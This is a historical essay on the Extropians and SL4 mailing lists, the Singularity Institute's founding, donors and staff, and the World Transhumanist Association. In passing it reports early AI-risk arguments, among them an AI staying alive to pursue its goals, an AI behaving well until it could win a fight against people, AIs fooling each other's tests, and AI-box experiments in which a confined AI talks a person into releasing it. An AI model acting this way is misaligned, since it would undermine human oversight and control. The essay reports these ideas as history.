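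| Later idea | Earliest statement found | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Clemmensen, April 1996 (essay); Clemmensen, 23 September 1996 (list) | An intelligence that is part computer can keep improving itself |
| Slow takeoff | Hanson, 23 September 1996 | AI speeds up growth without an explosion |
| Race between developers | Clemmensen, April 1996 (essay) | Another group will finish while the careful one hesitates |
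| Orthogonality | Bostrom, quoted by Yudkowsky, 6 December 1998 | Superintelligence does not imply morality |
| Badly specified goals | Yudkowsky, 6 December 1998 | A rigid definition of "human" leads to endless suffering |
| Tool AI | Brown, 7 December 1998 | Build a system with one goal that cannot rewrite itself |
| Testing AIs in confinement | Hanson, by 10 December 1998 | Select the AIs that behave morally, then release them |
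| Preservation of goals | Bostrom, 24 February 1999 | An AI will not want to change its fundamental values |
| Drift of values | Brown, 25 February 1999 | Self-modification may change values beyond recognition |
| Instrumental convergence | den Otter, 9 January 2000 | An AI with goals must stay alive to achieve them |

The "earliest found" appearance of an argument may not be its first, because the list's earlier messages are missing and some of the ideas are much older than the list. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of machine takeover to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, and credits I. J. Good with describing both an intelligence explosion and the need for human-friendly goals in 1959.

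All the statements in the table come from six people, on a list that discussed everything from cryonics to encryption. Some subscribers were unsure even what the singularity was. In October 1997 one told Clemmensen that he was confused by how other members used the word. In July 1998 another subscriber, Bryan Moss, wrote that he was always hearing about the singularity but was not sure he understood it. One version he had heard was that the human population would become infinite. Clemmensen replied to his message.

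## Why did SL4 split off, and what did its members do?

Subscribers who already took the singularity for granted had to keep returning to questions like Moss's. In response, Yudkowsky graded people by how much of the future they could hear about calmly, then started the SL4 list for those in the top grade.

### Shock levels

Yudkowsky published his scale of "future shock levels" in 1999. It has five levels, and he said roughly who belonged at each.

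| Shock level | Example of an idea | Who takes it calmly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality | Programmers and early adopters |
| 2 | Medicine that ends death from old age | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The singularity | Very few people |

Yudkowsky meant the scale as a guide to explaining ideas. People could usually cope with an idea one level above their own, but two levels was too much. Someone still uneasy about virtual reality could hear about the end of ageing, but uploading would frighten them even if they believed in it. The Foresight Institute told readers in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that they had probably picked the right level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky".

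People soon began using the levels to describe what fascinated them, but in October 2000 Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted to measure what a person took in stride. He put New Agers at about minus three by that standard, because the pyramids still impressed them.

The scale gave him a reason to start a separate list. Most Extropians were at level 3 by his reckoning, so people who found superintelligence alarming or absurd would keep interrupting discussions of it on their list. On a list called SL4, for Shock Level Four, members could assume that nobody needed persuading. But the scale had no place for someone who understood a level 4 idea, felt calm about it and thought it was wrong. Hanson had taken that position in the arguments about runaway growth since 1996.

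### The Singularitarian list of 1999

In September 1998, before Yudkowsky started SL4, another Extropian, Mitchell Porter, set up a specialised list on the nature of superintelligence. He was replying to den Otter, who had urged people to follow the relevant technologies and get rich enough to pay for a research facility. Den Otter (1998) quoted Porter's announcement the same day in *Singularity mailing list*.

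Yudkowsky started his first list seven months later. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) invited "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the singularity about, to do it "as fast as possible" by sharing advice, contacts and money. He repeated three complaints about the Extropians list, which he called the parent of the new one, saying that it had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts.

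The announcement gives the launch date as 11 April 1999 in its opening, but as "Sunday, March 11th" in the charter further down. "March" is a slip for "April", because the archive dates the message to Monday 5 April, which makes 11 April a Sunday and 11 March a Thursday.

Yudkowsky approved each member himself. He wanted people with time, brains, influence or money. He thought the movement had plenty of brains but little money, so he was willing to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Everyone else had to spell and reason properly and stay on topic. Members were to treat messages as semi-confidential unless the writer marked them public.

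Yudkowsky's rules limited debate to one response to an article and one answer from its author, according to the fuller copy of the announcement. Anyone who wanted to continue had to go back to the Extropians list or wait a week and post a counter-article of equal quality. Members could vote on a common position, but needed at least 80% support before saying what "Singularitarians" believed.

The charter also excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable. A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, and could argue normally about anything too sensitive for public discussion. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's ongoing dispute with Bostrom and den Otter about whether a superintelligence would be good for people was off topic. The charter does not address the danger that an AI might harm anyone.

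The list was part of a larger programme. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out the technologies and resources he thought the programme required and proposed an institution to carry it out. In the version of *The Singularitarian Principles* dated 1 January 2000, he tried to define what made someone a Singularitarian. He first wanted principles exact enough to apply even to Singularitarian AIs, but only four met that standard. Others also took part, including Gordon Worley, whose *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* answered common questions for readers who already knew transhumanism.

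### SL4 begins

SL4 was running by 12 March 2000, when a subscriber named Patrick sent the list a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because anything that copies itself is hard to recall. By coincidence, Yudkowsky posted *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* to the Extropians list the same day.

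The conversation soon dropped below level 4. In a reply in SL4's archive, the chief executive of Fact Technologies recommended his firm's products as an answer to Joy. His working example of what he called "social automation" was a telephone secretary that he considered as competent as a high-school intern.

SL4 began on the same free hosting service as the Singularitarian list. By October 2000 it had moved to sysopmind.com, a name that recalls Yudkowsky's planned Sysop Mind, and by 2003 it had its own address at sl4.org. It allowed the long arguments that the 1999 charter had sent elsewhere, but Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list. It was moderated, with a preference for advanced subjects over "rehashing the basics".

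That message announced SL4's first live chat, on 9 February 2002. The Extropy Institute lent its chat server, so the split had evidently not been a quarrel. The channel became permanent and was more relaxed than the list. On its page about the channel, SL4 promised a dozen or more people at any hour and warned newcomers that whoever answered their questions might think "the Singularity is a kind of fish". The page also said that many of the same people used the Extropians' channel and one called #immortal.

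The list also had a wiki where members could post longer work. The best known was Yudkowsky's essay *Collective Volition*, which proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. Yudkowsky (2004) announced the essay on Foresight's site in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, joking that unless he heard objections before the singularity, he would assume the whole species was happy for him to go ahead.

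### Goertzel: AIs that grow up helping people

Ben Goertzel was running an AI company, Webmind, when another member asked him on SL4 whether he worried about runaway AI. He answered on 1 October 2000 that he had no "big" concerns about an AI turning evil for reasons of its own, and worried more about evil people using it. He argued that an AI on the internet would have no built-in urge to attack humans, because it would succeed by being useful to them and would not grow up among predators and prey.

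Yudkowsky had given den Otter much the same answer in March. Neither answer addresses the risk that an AI without any aggression would still harm people who are in its way.

Goertzel attached part of a forthcoming book that was less reassuring than his answer. In it he imagined a community of AIs, also called Webminds, each designed to become happier when the others were happy. His company's simulations suggested that such a community would work well, but a single selfish Webmind could exploit the rest and rule them, and others would copy it. He thought no authority could keep selfish programs off the internet, because nobody owned it. The only remedy he saw was for compassionate Webminds to refuse to deal with selfish ones. To do that, they would have to recognise selfishness from outside, and he expected Webminds to learn to fool one another's tests.

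He still doubted that they would go to war, because they could change themselves much faster than humans can. He thought they might be rewriting their own code within a decade or so. Billy Brown had considered the same ability the main reason to fear such a system.

Goertzel's message survives partly because Brian Atkins, a director of the new Singularity Institute, forwarded it to the Extropians list the next day. Atkins was arguing there with Eugene Leitl, a more alarmed critic than Goertzel, who had stayed on the older list. Leitl wanted a temporary halt to some AI research and thought the world might need "Turing Police" to enforce it. He asked the institute to check that it would end up with what it was trying to build, especially if it used evolutionary methods. Atkins replied that it had no plans to use them and suggested that Goertzel should worry Leitl more.

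Later that month Yudkowsky described his own disagreement with Goertzel, who he said was imagining an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and operated within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The second position is easier to defend because a fast rise only has to be possible. The extra precautions have a downside, though, if they delay a careful project while a careless one continues.

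They also disagreed about method. As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel believed that nobody could work out a full theory of AI morality in advance, and that programmers would learn what they needed by raising a young AI. That approach requires time to learn, so this disagreement also depended on how fast an AI would develop.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel remained on good terms. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's book-length treatment of the subject, carried an endorsement from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But Goertzel never accepted the institute's conclusion. He later wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he agreed advanced AI might be an existential risk, but had not found a clear logical argument anywhere for the institute's much stronger claim.

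### Hibbard: regulation and smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought unregulated AI would probably be unsafe. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to do. In May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. His first objection was that the guidelines ignored politics. Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day or so, and the argument went on for the rest of the month.

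Hibbard wanted to give an AI the right values and let it reason freely. He said that well-adjusted people should teach young AIs, that the public should monitor these teachers, and that they should pass the same sort of screening as people who control major weapons. Durant Schoon (2003), another member, quoted this passage and objected to it.

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said none had yet done so. Hibbard answered that his case for regulation rested on how likely unsafe AI was without it. He also supplied a draft rule, which the institute had requested, according to his *SIAI critique* (2003). Yudkowsky's challenge was fair, but failing to meet it would not have shown that AI was safe to leave unregulated.

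The sharpest exchange was about what the AI should value. Hibbard proposed human happiness, which the AI would learn to recognise from faces, voices and body language with help from experts on behaviour. Yudkowsky replied on 29 May, in a passage Hibbard quoted, that a drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" could satisfy this goal. He added that the system would appear to work as long as the AI lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it could not win a fight against them. He had not raised this objection in 1998 against Hanson's plan for selecting well-behaved AIs.

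Hibbard and Yudkowsky were still arguing three years later, after Yudkowsky criticised the happiness proposal in a draft chapter on AI risk. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. But an AI could easily tell them apart and still make smiley faces if its training had taught it to value them. Hibbard's objection is stronger if the AI's idea of happiness improves as it learns, but its makers would have to design it that way. In June 2006, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled him out because Hibbard had published his.

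### One subscriber's memory

*My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by someone who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, describes SL4 as the beginning of a community that later produced LessWrong and much of the AI safety movement. The writer admits he has forgotten a lot and spells Max More's name "Moore". He is also not sure which of the famous people he remembers were on SL4, though Goertzel certainly was.

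According to the account, an important topic on SL4 was whether AI was dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky argued that it was. That was his position in 2003, but not in the list's first months, when he still wanted an AI soon. In November 2000 he told the Extropians that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI because he had assumed an objective morality. His view changed during SL4's first year.

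It also says that the list began to die down after a couple of years, around the time people moved to live chat. The first chat did take place about two years after the list started. The list may well have become quieter, but the quarrels with Hibbard in 2003 and 2006 show that it was still active.

John Clark (2025), another veteran, remembers in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* that he shared a mailing list with Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s. That is too early for SL4 but fits the Extropians list. Clark was recommending Goertzel's rebuttal of Yudkowsky's new book, 25 years after Goertzel and Yudkowsky's exchange on SL4.

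### A forum of equals?

Several members contradicted Yudkowsky at length, and some brought their own ideas. Justin Corwin reported on a series of "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Rolf Nelson used the list to propose deterring a hostile AI by making it suspect that it was in a simulation. Hibbard saw some improvement in the theory he had attacked. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that Yudkowsky's essay and recent SL4 messages no longer relied on undefined words such as "good", though he thought they still neglected politics.

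At least three participants later worked on the subject or wrote about it for a wider public. According to *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and chaired an AGI company. Wei Dai wrote a sequence of posts on decision theory for LessWrong, which he described in *everything-list and the Singularity* to members of a separate mailing list that he had founded. Hibbard kept writing about AI for the public, and his page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists a letter on unfriendly robots that *The New York Times* printed in 2017.

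But the subject was usually Yudkowsky's work. He had started the list and named it after his own scale, and Goertzel and Hibbard were both arguing with him about his designs. Members also discussed his institute. When press coverage brought it sudden attention in April 2001, a subscriber calling himself Arctic Fox directed people to recent SL4 threads on whether to develop a seed AI in the open and how the institute should handle the media. Hibbard thought the group shared a contempt for the general public and said that arguing with them reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The recollection, which is much friendlier, describes members deciding that they were "all too stupid to help" with Friendly AI. It presents the community as growing stronger later, once it could no longer rely on Yudkowsky as its leader.

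On this evidence, SL4 was open to opponents, and its members had a real part in testing Yudkowsky's ideas. But it was not a forum of equals, because he largely decided which ideas they tested.

### The end of the list

Discussion moved to the blog Overcoming Bias from late 2006 and then to LessWrong. Anyone could read and comment there without subscribing to a mailing list. One writer was willing to subscribe himself but chose the blog because he expected that many of his readers wouldn't subscribe. Former readers also complained that SL4 had been repetitive and, despite its official policy, poorly moderated.

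In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally closing the list and saving its messages, but the response was mixed and muted. He then compared the list's traffic with that of other sites and found LessWrong about a thousand times busier. About a month later he unsubscribed, reporting that nothing but spam had arrived since his last message.

Dai wanted to preserve the archive in a searchable form. He had asked Yudkowsky for the original files a few years earlier and got no answer. A copy of the archive generated in July 2013 is now on Dai's website.

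## Who founded, paid for and staffed the Singularity Institute?

The Singularity Institute, whose plans SL4 members discussed, began as a partnership between Extropians. Yudkowsky had a design for a self-improving AI, and Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, they met on the Extropians list, where both had participated for several years before the institute was founded.

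### Atlanta, July 2000

In September 1999 Yudkowsky asked the list how other nonprofits had started and, above all, "what would have to be in place for the potential to exist". On 18 May 2000, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced 180 kilobytes of text on how to build a seed AI and declared that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He had no organisation of his own yet, so he signed as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute. He hoped to print the document in time to take it to Foresight.

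Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to the institute's own "About" page, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes. They founded it in Atlanta under Georgia's nonprofit corporation law.

The 2005 article gives the date as 22 July and names only Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky. A later version, which another blog copied as *Singularity Institute* (2011), adds Sabine Atkins and describes her as an internet entrepreneur too. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also lists three founders. The institute's tax return for 2000 confirms the month but not the day. The "About" page is the best evidence for both the date and the founders, because the institute's officers knew who had set it up and had no obvious reason to invent a third founder. The 22 July date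 may be a slip, or the day the founders took some other step, such as signing the papers.

Atkins signed his messages as a director and Yudkowsky signed his as a research fellow, a title he still held in 2004. On 1 September 2000, eight months after publishing *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete. He said he did so because the institute now existed and his new design had changed his strategy for building an AI.

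### What the institute was for

The first public question about the Singularity Institute's purpose came from Natasha Vita-More, who was president of the Extropy Institute by 2004. She asked on the Extropians list whether the new body would study the coming singularity and ways of dealing with it, or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He said that he and his colleagues had analysed the options enough to know that this one was significantly more promising than any other, and that time was valuable. Atkins quoted the exchange on 3 September 2000. He added that another futurist, John Smart, was already working on the "other stuff", meaning research on the singularity, spreading the idea and eventually holding conferences.

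The institute received its tax exemption the following spring. In a notice on Foresight's website, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching a seed AI. It was also studying Friendly AI and starting to "evangelize" it to other AI projects.

On 23 July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a new programming language for writing a seed AI, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the 2005 article, the institute shelved Flare within a year because it had decided that inventing a language showed ignorance of the theory the problem required. It officially cancelled the project in 2003.

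American charities state their main purpose each year in a tax return called Form 990, so the institute's returns show how it described itself over time. Timelines quotes four versions of the statement.

| Tax years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and foster a community of researchers |
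| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one "as necessary" |

The word "safe" first appeared in 2007, and human survival in 2010. Building an AI was the whole purpose in the first version but only a fallback in the last. "Friendly" appeared from the first return onward, but this is weak evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000. Charities normally prepare each year's return during the following year, and by the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was publishing *Creating Friendly AI*. His answer to Vita-More, which is closer to the founding, does not mention friendliness or danger.

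In 2004 the institute was using both kinds of language, so the change was less tidy than it looks in the table. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post from April, quotes the institute's website as saying that it was "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The next month the institute's new executive director, Emerson (2004), sent SL4 its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. The bulletin described a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until somebody had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. Nobody knew how to prove that, so the institute was in effect promising not to build yet.

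In the bulletin, the institute still presented building a seed AI, "the world's first artificial general intelligence", as the centre of its work. It reported that the design was nearly complete but that the theory of how to make the AI Friendly was not. Its development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and it was looking for more. In a list of common questions, the institute said that accelerating AI would accelerate the singularity and that Friendly AI would protect the singularity's "integrity". It evidently thought AI could be developed both quickly and safely, provided its own team built it.

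Outsiders were slow to notice the new emphasis. Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel*, a biography of the investor written after he had become a donor, still said the institute "promotes the development of artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later gave the institute millions of dollars, made the opposite mistake about the early years, writing that the institute's founding mission was to "help humanity prepare".

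### Money before Thiel

The institute did not take tax-deductible donations for its first eight months. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute could now accept them by cheque or PayPal.

Later histories usually credit Brian and Sabine Atkins with the institute's first funding, but the amount is uncertain. The fullest study of the early tax returns is *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) by Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate. It covers the returns for 2002 to 2009 but leaves blank the rows for 2000 and 2001, when the founders' own money would have mattered most.

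From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the study, quotes the returns as describing his work as "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity". The institute also stated in the returns that no public funds went into the grants, because Yudkowsky was an officer. If "public" meant donations from ordinary supporters, somebody close to the institute must have paid him, and Atkins is the obvious candidate. But "public funds" may have meant only government money. By 2004 the institute was openly asking supporters to pay Yudkowsky's salary, which is hard to reconcile with the first reading.

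The clearest record of the early donors is the May 2004 bulletin, in which Emerson thanked all nine who had given in March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and Michael Wilson and an anonymous donor gave $200 each. Jason Joachim had promised $150 a month, David Hansen $100, and Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas $10 each.

The monthly gifts come to $280, or $560 over the two months. Adding the single gifts produces a total of

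$7,000 + $1,200 + $400 + $560 = $9,160.

Evans and Rauhala gave $8,200 of this, or about 90%, and Evans alone gave 76%. Counting the monthly gifts only once raises their combined share to 92%. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the institute's 2024 spending as $6.51 million, a rate at which the two months' donations would have lasted about twelve hours.

The same bulletin appealed for money to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. The institute wanted major donors to pledge a total of $10,000, which it would use to match smaller gifts over 90 days, raising up to $20,000 in all. Joachim had pledged the first $2,000. The appeal apparently raised more than planned, since according to the 2005 article a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" brought in $35,000 between July and October 2004. The institute had about $32,450 at the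 end of that year.

On this evidence, the network supported the institute before any famous investor did, but most of the money came from a few people. Reinhart had expected to find many small gifts from futurism enthusiasts. The returns instead showed a heavy reliance on a few large donors, and he wrote that he "must have been out to lunch". The bulletin shows the same pattern two years before Thiel gave money, when giving $7,000 was enough to make someone the main patron.

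### Thiel and the larger donors

Peter Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal and ran a hedge fund, began supporting the institute by offering to match other people's donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Timelines reports that the campaign reached the limit, which would make $200,000 in all, or about 22 times what the institute had received in those two months of 2004. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the campaign ended.

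Reinhart found three large gifts in a tax return for 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. These gifts totaled $323,000 and made up most of the year's donations. A commenter on Reinhart's draft wondered whether Thiel gave more than everyone else combined, but his 2007 gift was at most 39% of that year's total.

The institute's $400,000 matching challenge in 2007 had several "matching fund donors", whom its announcement thanked, although *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, on the blog Fight Aging!, described the challenge as "funded by Peter Thiel". The $400,000 was the most these donors would pay if other supporters gave as much. According to the tax return, Thiel gave less than a third of that amount that year.

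With this money, the institute began to pay its main officers salaries in 2006, and Yudkowsky's research grants ended. His reported pay for 2009 was $95,550, which he said included his January 2010 salary because of a payroll company error. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered an embezzlement that the institute put at $118,803, almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

Thiel also supported related organisations. In *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes*, Xconomy described an event at which he offered to match each guest's gifts to eight organisations, up to $1,000 per organisation. The eight included the Singularity Institute, Foresight and Humanity Plus, the new name of the World Transhumanist Association. Several of the causes would have been familiar to someone who had followed the Extropians in the 1990s. The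 reporter estimated that 200 people attended, so Thiel would have given at most $1.6 million in total, or $200,000 to any one organisation.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists the Thiel Foundation among the contributors who have each given at least $500,000 in total. Edwin Evans is on the same list, as a co-founder of the company Linc Global, and is almost certainly the man who gave $7,000 in 2004. In December 2010 he and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 of other people's donations. Evans supported the institute before Thiel did and was still giving nearly seven years later, but he is almost unknown outside its donor lists.

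### The people who did the work

Most of the institute's early workers were volunteers. In 2004 they met online every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern time to plan and share out tasks. The institute thanked nine of them by name in the May bulletin, including Nick Hay, Tommy McCabe and Shilpa Kukunooru.

Christian Rovner had coordinated the volunteers since September 2002. The 2005 article calls this a full-time position, but it also calls the executive director who arrived in 2004 the institute's second full-time employee. Yudkowsky was presumably the first, so Rovner was probably unpaid. Emerson singled him out for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks".

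Michael Roy Ames, another of the nine, set up a Canadian branch in 2004 because Canadians could not claim tax relief on gifts to a charity in Georgia. They could claim it on gifts to a local charity once the Canada Revenue Agency had recognised it.

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. His field was nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising, and he had helped the futurist John Smart organise the first Accelerating Change conference at Stanford. In 2000, Atkins had been happy to leave conferences to Smart. Under Emerson, the institute began to do the kind of work that Atkins had called the "other stuff" that year.

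Emerson's first campaign used the Hollywood film *I, Robot*, loosely based on Isaac Asimov's stories and due in cinemas on 16 July 2004. The institute wanted a website explaining why Asimov's three laws of robotics would not make real machines moral. In the bulletin, it asked supporters to design the site, write for it and improve its search ranking. The site went online two days before the film opened, and the technology site Slashdot linked to it.

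In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. Thiel's first challenge began ten months later. Another commenter on Reinhart's draft suspected that Thiel would never have supported an institute in Atlanta. The timing fits that idea but does not prove it. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Summit became an annual conference, and in 2010 it made a profit.

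Emerson left in early 2009. During his five years the institute gained its largest early donor, started its conference and moved to California, yet Timelines still lists "who is Tyler Emerson?" as a question to be answered.

Michael Anissimov was the institute's public voice after Yudkowsky. He volunteered for about two years, which included giving a talk for the institute at the World Transhumanist Association's 2003 conference at Yale, and became its part-time advocacy director in April 2004. He represented the institute at conferences, approached other communities and wrote introductions to its ideas for a general audience. He moved to California and went full-time in August 2005, became media director in 2009 and left in January 2013.

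Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, joined as an associate researcher on 1 June 2004. He was the second official researcher after Yudkowsky. The same day, the institute published a description of the people it wanted to build a seed AI. A Michael Wilson had donated $200 a few weeks before he joined, but the name is too common to be sure they were the same person.

The institute's most surprising appointment was Ben Goertzel, Yudkowsky's old opponent on SL4, who became director of research in 2007. The institute had promised not to build AI before completing its theory, which Goertzel criticized, but in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Goertzel's company Novamente donated code it had written since 2001, and Google paid for 11 interns to work on the project that summer. Goertzel's role at the institute did not extend beyond OpenCog,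 and he stepped down in 2010 after the institute lost interest in the project.

### Who came from the lists?

The best-documented cases are near the top of the institute. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins both wrote to the Extropians, and Atkins's messages from September and October 2000 survive in the archive. Goertzel was on SL4 years before he had a job at the institute. Rolf Nelson, another SL4 member, wrote a paper on forecasting with four others, including Anissimov and a Tom McCabe, who is probably the 2004 volunteer. People connected with the institute presented the paper in 2009. None of the accounts that name Sabine Atkins as a founder explains how she became involved.

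Emerson and Anissimov are harder to link to a particular network. Emerson posted to SL4, but his announcement of Anissimov's job and the May 2004 bulletin were official business that any new director would have sent there. As far as is known, he came to the institute through Smart's conference. Anissimov's volunteer work and his talk at Yale tie him to the wider transhumanist movement, but they don't show which list, if any, brought him to the institute.

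The institute also put money back into that movement. It sponsored TransVision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, in Toronto in 2004 and in Caracas in 2005. Nick Bostrom, who chaired the association, and Vita-More both spoke in Toronto. Bostrom joined the institute's advisory board in October 2004.

The gifts from Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell are well documented, but they do not show that any of the three belonged to either list. The 2005 article describes the main donors as transhumanists and futurists who feared rogue AI more than nuclear or biological weapons, but it does not name them. The 2004 bulletin names eight donors but does not record how they heard of the institute. This matters most for Evans, because the network supplied at least three-quarters of that spring's money if he found the institute through the lists, and at most a quarter if he did not.

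## How did transhumanists come to run an institute at Oxford?

The Singularity Institute began with a few donors and a group of volunteers who met online. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened five years later, had paid staff, university offices and a patron with no known connection to the mailing lists. Its founder, Nick Bostrom, had a long connection to them. Before he won the patron's money, he had spent years trying to turn transhumanism into something academics would take seriously.

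### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. Bostrom wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that they wanted a home for transhumanists of every political persuasion and a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", without the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier gatherings. He did not say which gatherings, but Extropian ones were the obvious candidates. Pearce had little in common with the Extropians politically. He was a utilitarian who hoped to abolish suffering in humans and animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering.

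*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) dates the association to 1997 and names only Bostrom as its organiser. Bostrom's account is better evidence because he was there and gave half the credit to someone else.

The association had two founding documents, a short Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of questions and answers. Bostrom put the list together, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. Pearce, Max More, the feminist and disability-rights activist Kathryn Aegis, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, all contributed ideas. More helped write the founding texts even though the association was a rival to his own institute, so the two groups had not fully separated.

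The Declaration raised different concerns from More's *Extropian Principles*. Its fifth point warned against losing the benefits of technology through needless bans, but also against an accident or war in which advanced technology wiped out all intelligent life. Its second point called for systematic research into coming technologies and their long-term consequences. The Declaration also committed the association to the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and to supporting no political party. The questions and answers accepted that a society might tax and redistribute wealth if enhancement made inequality worse.

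Extinction was therefore among the association's official concerns from the start, although the Declaration did not single out AI as a cause. Hughes contrasted this with the Extropians, who in his view generally "waved off" talk of catastrophe as fixable or worth the risk. That contrast is too sharp, because Bostrom had himself warned about superintelligence on the Extropians list, where den Otter and Billy Brown were also worried.

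The political difference between the Extropians and European transhumanists is easier to show. In a poll of the Extropians in early 2002, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, more than 80% were men, and more than half were under thirty. European transhumanists tended to be less devoted to free markets. One of them, Max Rasmussen, reported with pleasure that a 1999 European conference had opened with "a bleeding heart humanist socialist and a nice person".

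For its first few years the WTA was a loose network of people on the internet. After Bostrom, who was teaching at Yale, met James Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker in 2001, Hughes became secretary and the association adopted a constitution, elected a board with Bostrom as chair and incorporated in Connecticut. It had about 1,500 basic members in 2002. By the time Bostrom wrote his history, it had about 3,000 in more than 100 countries. All its work depended on volunteers.

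Hughes acknowledged in a footnote to *The Politics of Transhumanism* that some Extropians suspected him of trying to use the WTA to promote left-wing politics. The Extropy Institute had nonetheless formally affiliated with the association by March 2002. The two organisations disagreed about politics and how to present transhumanism, but they shared members, authors and most of their hopes.

### Hughes's advice

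On 6 January 2002 Hughes invited the Extropians to read his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*. In the abstract he posted with it, he told transhumanists to distance themselves from their "anarcho-capitalist roots" and to accept government action on the fairness, safety and effectiveness of new technologies. He thought this would win them a larger audience.

Hughes argued that people resist a technology less when somebody accountable is looking after their interests. Unions are less likely to oppose automation if the government retrains workers and provides a safety net. Neighbours are less likely to fight a new power plant if a public agency checks that it is safe. Expensive treatments to extend life would be more acceptable if the state subsidised them. Hughes conceded that regulation would slow innovation at first, but expected it to help in the long run. *Why democratic transhumanism*,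 his message to the same list, likewise proposed to "reassure the public" by showing how a democracy could regulate technologies and limit their ill effects.

Hughes acknowledged that his advice was partly about public relations, but he also believed in it as politics, since he wanted transhumanists to value equality and solidarity as well as liberty. He mainly had in mind the kind of safety that regulators already provided for medicines and factories. He did not advise anyone to warn the public about superintelligence, and he dismissed the singularity as a "techno-Rapture" for alienated enthusiasts. His essay also cannot be the reason Bostrom worried about AI, because Bostrom had already been warning about superintelligence for three years when it appeared.

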